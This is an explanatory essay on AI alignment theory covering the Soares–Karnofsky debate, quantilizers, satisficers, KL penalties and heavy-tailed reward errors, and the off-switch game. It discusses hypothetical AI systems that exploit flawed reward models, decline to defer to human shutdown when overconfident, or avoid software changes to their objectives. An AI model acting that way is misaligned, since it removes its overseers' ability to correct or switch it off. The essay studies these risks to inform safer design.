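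Soares was about 85 per cent confident that the difficulty was real. Karnofsky thought it possible but much less likely. He suspected that a system could do excellent research without reflecting much on its own goals, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough to stop it from doing obviously terrible things. Still, he found the argument much more reasonable than those based on coherence theorems. It is also harder to dismiss, since it requires only a system whose skill at overcoming obstacles extends further than its restraint, not a maximiser with a simple utility function.

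The two men also discussed what would change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if AI systems made serious contributions to safety research while still being poor at basic reasoning and showing little sign of reflecting on their goals. Karnofsky would reconsider if AI was often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but made no comparable contributions to safety research. Soares doubted the evidence would be clear, because he regarded much existing safety research as hopeless and he and Karnofsky might disagree about what counted as progress.

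Byrnes accepts part of the objection. He expects powerful AI systems to care about the distant future, and criticises people who think that one could be built without any such preferences. But he denies that these systems must care only about the distant future. People have preferences about both outcomes and conduct, and they have still invented rocket engines. An agent with both could make long-term plans, debug its own code and do original research, while rejecting plans that would take control away from people.

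He also considers the hypothesis that, as an agent becomes cleverer and reflects more, even a weak preference about the distant future will override a strong preference about conduct. One argument is that ideas like honesty and manipulation become fuzzy when an agent thinks hard about them, whereas the state of the world is easier to pin down. In a comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Byrnes says he isn't persuaded. An agent that cares about honesty would usually use its present preferences to judge a plan to stop caring about honesty, and so reject it. But Byrnes grants that an agent that wanted only to be virtuous might still build a ruthless successor by accident.

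His answer holds for deliberate self-modification, but developers also modify systems by training them. If breaking a rule improves a system's results and nobody notices, training on results will weaken its preference for keeping the rule, even if the system would have chosen to keep that preference. So even if competence doesn't require a system to care only about outcomes, developers may have to keep rewarding good conduct for as long as they reward results.

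Byrnes sees competition as a further problem. Other things being equal, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants people to stay in control. Another participant replied that a single-minded agent might still create agents unlike itself. An AI that wanted to map one branch of mathematics, for example, might do better by creating researchers who enjoyed mathematics in general. But it would create them because they served its own purpose, so this possibility offers little reassurance to people whose control gets in the AI's way.

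## Limiting optimisation and keeping the objective open to correction

In many of the earlier examples, a flawed objective caused most of its damage when pursued to the extreme, as when an agent took the last of 100 units away from a good it didn't count. Developers might therefore keep a flawed objective but limit how hard a system pursues it. They might also build a system that is unsure what its objective should be and lets people correct it.

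### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative to maximising in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a maximiser whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its objective and picks one at random from the best fraction q. If q is 10 per cent, it picks from the top tenth. If q is 1, it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions a trader might take.

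A quantilizer can make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If the traders would take a catastrophic action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with a q of 1 per cent takes it at most once in 10,000. With a q of 0.01 per cent, the limit is once in 100. This holds even if the catastrophic action scores highest on the objective. But the limit applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates. An agent that runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 in each of 10,000 independent decisions has a 63 per cent chance of taking the catastrophic action at least once.

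The same reasoning covers smaller harms. As Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Taylor proved that if the harm an objective leaves out averages at most k under the trusted distribution, it averages at most k/q for the quantilizer. The table uses invented figures for a delivery robot that samples from the behaviour of human drivers, who cause hidden harm equivalent to an average of one parcel a day.

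| q | Average parcels delivered | Greatest average hidden cost | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 10% | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| 1% | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| 0.01% | 84 | 10,000 | −9,916 |

A moderate q gives the best guarantee here. Taylor also proved that no other kind of strategy can guarantee more if people know only the average hidden harm and whatever the objective omits can only make things worse. Carey shows that the second condition matters. If the omitted effects could be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because the drivers' average might include a huge benefit that offsets a huge harm, and a quantilizer might discard the benefit and keep the harm.

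Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed objectives, using demonstrations by human players. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent exploited the flaw every time. In a walking game, its objective was how far the figure leaned forward, so it made the figure fall over. The quantilizers did better than this agent in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the walking game, with a q of 1 per cent. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, one of which, a pinball game, was the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. One reason may be that the quantilizers had to learn the correct distribution from a limited number of demonstrations, and so only approximated it.

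A language model trained on human writing could supply the trusted distribution for more general work. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that this would help much, because a quantilizer becomes more dangerous than the underlying model to the same extent that it becomes more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since the obvious way to get an answer from the top 0.01 per cent is to generate about 10,000 answers and keep the best. The distribution may also be untrustworthy, because people write about deceptive machines as well as honest scientists. A brilliant answer may be more likely to come from a rare passage in which the model is imitating a machine that only pretends to help.

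### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose utility is above some threshold. An extreme plan can pass the threshold as easily as a modest one, so satisficing may not be safer than maximising.

Turner and Tadepalli include satisficers among the decision-makers that tend to keep their options open. Their satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, from all the outcomes that are good enough. In one example, one action leads to either of two outcomes and another action leads to a third. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent accepts anything worth at least 3. In two of the six possible ways to assign these values, the third outcome is worth 0, so the agent is certain to end up with one of the pair. In the other four, it is equally likely to end up with one of the pair or with the third outcome, so no assignment makes the third outcome more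 likely than the pair.

In the four-state tree, this kind of satisficer can be even less likely to switch off than a maximiser. Suppose the utilities are 10, 6, 3 and 0 and the agent accepts anything worth at least 2. A maximiser switches off in the 6 of 24 ways to assign these utilities to the states where "off" is best. The satisficer never has more than a one-in-three chance of switching off, because at least two of A, B and C always meet that threshold too.

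A satisficer's safety depends on how it chooses among acceptable options. One that searched through familiar plans and stopped at the first acceptable one might be quite safe, but because the plans were familiar rather than because of the threshold. A quantilizer relies on familiarity explicitly, by sampling from what trusted people do. If it instead sampled from all possible plans with equal probability, it would lose most of its protection, because a large share of those plans might be dangerous.

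### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues argue that a highly capable agent needs a prohibitive amount of information to pursue a fixed objective safely. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a more limited agent. The agent starts from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences, with equal probability on each. It then chooses a new distribution P over policies to maximise

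λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P‖P₀),

where P₀ is the starting distribution and the KL divergence measures how far P has moved from it. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays where it started, and as λ grows it approaches a maximiser. The solution is to multiply each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × its proxy score) and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

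Suppose 1,000 policies look equally good in advance. In fact, 600 are ordinary, with a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.2. Another 399 are good, with a true value of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.6. The last is a disaster, with a true value of −1 but a proxy score of 1.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average true value | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 1.5% |
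| 10 | 0.66 | 12% |
| 20 | −0.78 | 88% |

Light pressure helps because the proxy is right about most policies. Heavy pressure concentrates on the one policy where it is most wrong.

Marklund and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy carrying no more information than that and a positive λ with which the agent does better than the starting policies. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may really be better than others. Their proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is as likely to help a good policy as a bad one, so the first slight increase in pressure favours good policies on average.

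The theorem does not guarantee this for every poor proxy. If a proxy gave high scores to bad policies and low scores to good ones, even the slightest pressure would make things worse. The theorem also doesn't give a way to find the right λ. A developer could raise the pressure gradually and stop when results get worse, but only if the first bad result is reversible and the developer can measure the true value, which they couldn't write down to begin with. In the table, the average true value is much higher at λ = 5 than at the start, but a disaster is 15 times as likely.

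Marklund and colleagues see two common practices as ways of applying such a limit. Developers penalise a language model for moving too far from its earlier version, and they stop training early. Both also limit how much the system can achieve.

### When errors have heavy tails

A penalty on KL divergence limits how far an agent departs from its starting behaviour on average, and an agent can sometimes exploit the fact that only the average is limited. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They prove that the penalty can fail completely if the error has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

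Suppose the probability that the proxy reward overrates a response by more than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. If a model changes its behaviour so that they occur once in 100 responses, its average proxy reward rises by about 15 and its KL divergence by about 0.15. Errors above a million normally occur once in a billion billion responses and average 1.5 million. Producing one in every 100,000 responses also raises the average reward by about 15, but adds only 0.0003 to the KL divergence. By producing rarer and larger errors, the model can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL penalty. Nearly all its responses stay the same, so people don't benefit.

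This doesn't work if the errors have light tails. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), the same two changes each require a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can raise true utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues call a failure "catastrophic" when optimising the proxy ends up no better than not optimising at all. In their setup, this leaves people with a model as useful as the original, which is far from a disaster for humanity. The result would be more worrying if the rare responses were actions that could do permanent harm.

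They prove something similar for an agent that chooses at random among actions whose proxy reward is above a threshold, and suggest that this could describe a satisficer. If the proxy's errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually selects almost entirely for error. The average true utility of the accepted actions then falls back to what it was with no selection, so demanding more from a satisficer may gain nothing.

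To find out whether real errors have heavy tails, the researchers examined two open reward models, which score a language model's responses. The scores for tens of thousands of random or model-generated texts mostly looked light-tailed, though one case was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A language model that produced the highest-scoring of these 1 per cent of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03 and its KL divergence by more than 13. But the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors.

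Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found that true performance eventually falls as a model optimises a learned reward, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent, because responses that exploit a reward model may also have lower true utility.

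Developers can prevent the heavy-tail failure by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new error. A trading system whose reward stops falling after a loss of $1 million has no incentive to stop that loss from growing to $1 billion. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan propose a different penalty, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which they apply to how often an agent visits each state. It squares the change in each probability and divides the result by the original probability, so it penalises large increases in rare events especially heavily. In the example above, making errors over 1,000 happen once in 100 responses would give a divergence of about 100,000, and doing the same for errors over a million would give about 100 million. More generally, the average error can't rise by more than the square root of the product of the divergence and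 the error's original variance. A developer would still have to choose how strong to make the penalty.

### The pressure to loosen limits

Limiting optimisation makes a system perform worse on the measure its owner can see. In the table for the delivery robot, reducing q from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent raises deliveries from 70 to 84, while the guarantee falls from 60 to −9,916. The owner can count the parcels, but the hidden harm may not appear for years, or may affect somebody else.

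*explained simply quantilizers* points out that people can adjust the percentage, q, to suit their risk tolerance. But a company's tolerance may be much higher than the public's. Suppose a company would earn an extra $10 million by reducing q from 1 to 0.01 per cent, which could raise the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the company is worth $500 million and can't lose more than that, its expected loss rises by about $5 million, so the change is profitable. If the catastrophe would cost everyone else $100 billion, their expected loss rises by about $1 billion. The company has this incentive even without competitors, and a competitor with looser limits would strengthen it.

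### The off-switch game

Even a well-chosen limit on optimisation doesn't correct a wrong objective. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues studied a way to give an agent a reason to accept correction. In their model, a robot's objective is to do what a person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

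Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, while being off is worth 0. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the person always knows whether the plan is good, deferring to them has an expected value of 0.6, because they will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The robot therefore prefers to leave the off switch working. This preference comes from its uncertainty, so it needs no separate rule against disabling the switch.

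If the person makes the wrong choice 40 per cent of the time, they allow a good plan with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Deferring is then worth 0.2, the same as acting, and the advantage disappears. In general, if the plan is good with probability p and the person errs with probability e, deferring is worth p − e and acting is worth 2p − 1. Deferring is better only if

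e < 1 − p.

The robot should therefore defer only if the chance that its plan is bad is greater than the chance that the person is mistaken. As the robot learns what people want, its reason to defer gets weaker. If it is 99 per cent sure that a plan is good, it will ignore a person who errs 2 per cent of the time.

Acting without deferring is good for the person if the robot's confidence is justified. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure of plans that are good only 60 per cent of the time, acting yields 0.2 on average, while deferring would yield 0.58. This could happen if every objective the robot considers possible leaves out the same thing. A robot whose hypotheses are all about speed and cost would interpret a shutdown to protect cyclists as the person's mistake, and might become less willing to defer the next time.

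In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why an agent might not defer to humans: it may not value learning, and even if it does, it may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

The case for deferring rests on a result in decision theory: an expected-utility maximiser never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. An agent that does not maximise expected utility may turn that information down. Suppose an agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square root of the probability of doing at least that well. This rule makes the agent too optimistic about long shots. If the person errs 38 per cent of the time, deferring has a higher expected utility than acting, 0.22 against 0.2. But this agent values deferring at about 0.53 and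 acting at about 0.55, so it acts. The off-switch argument therefore depends on something close to step 1 of the argument for catastrophe, that capable agents maximise expected utility.

Neth's other reason applies to maximisers too. A person may approve a plan because they misunderstood it, or a stranger may press the switch. If the robot thinks the person's choice is wrong 45 per cent of the time, deferring is worth only 0.15 to it, and it acts instead of deferring even if the person is nearly always right. Developers could try to make the robot trust people's choices more, but a robot that trusted them completely would also obey someone trying to sabotage it.

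### Learning preferences during deployment

The game involves one plan and one decision, but the same idea can apply for as long as a system is in use. Marklund and colleagues suggest three ways for an agent to keep learning after deployment. The designer can give feedback on its behaviour, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn what the designer wants directly from the environment. For example, a manager might correct a delivery robot's routes, and the robot might ask before leaving a parcel with a neighbour and notice that customers keep moving parcels out of the rain.

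People then need to judge only the few outcomes the agent is considering, instead of preparing for every contingency. Marklund and colleagues present this as a promising alternative to limiting capabilities, which always sacrifices some of the system's value. They haven't proved that it works or identified the conditions under which it would prevent catastrophic performance.

Asking also takes time. Suppose the delay from each question lowers the robot's payoff by 0.05, and the person it asks never errs. With a plan that is good with probability 0.6, asking gains 0.4, so the robot asks. With a plan that is good with probability 0.97, asking gains only 0.03, so it goes ahead. If 1,000 such plans go ahead, about 30 will be bad. This may be acceptable when a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good, but not when it could do permanent harm. The robot would ask if it knew that the harm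 could be that large, so safety depends heavily on whether it recognises a dangerous plan before carrying it out. A company that wanted faster results could also increase the penalty for delay until the robot hardly ever asked.

Weaker optimisation can make correction easier, because a system that changes the world slowly gives people more time to notice what is wrong. But the system still needs a rule for what counts as evidence about people's preferences, and it may treat that rule as fixed. Suppose a drone learns where to deliver sandwiches from customers' calendars, and its developers discover that many customers never update them. The drone will use new calendar entries, but its current rule implies that a software change making it ignore calendars would lead to worse deliveries. It therefore has a reason to avoid the change, unless the rule also counts the developers' decision as evidence.
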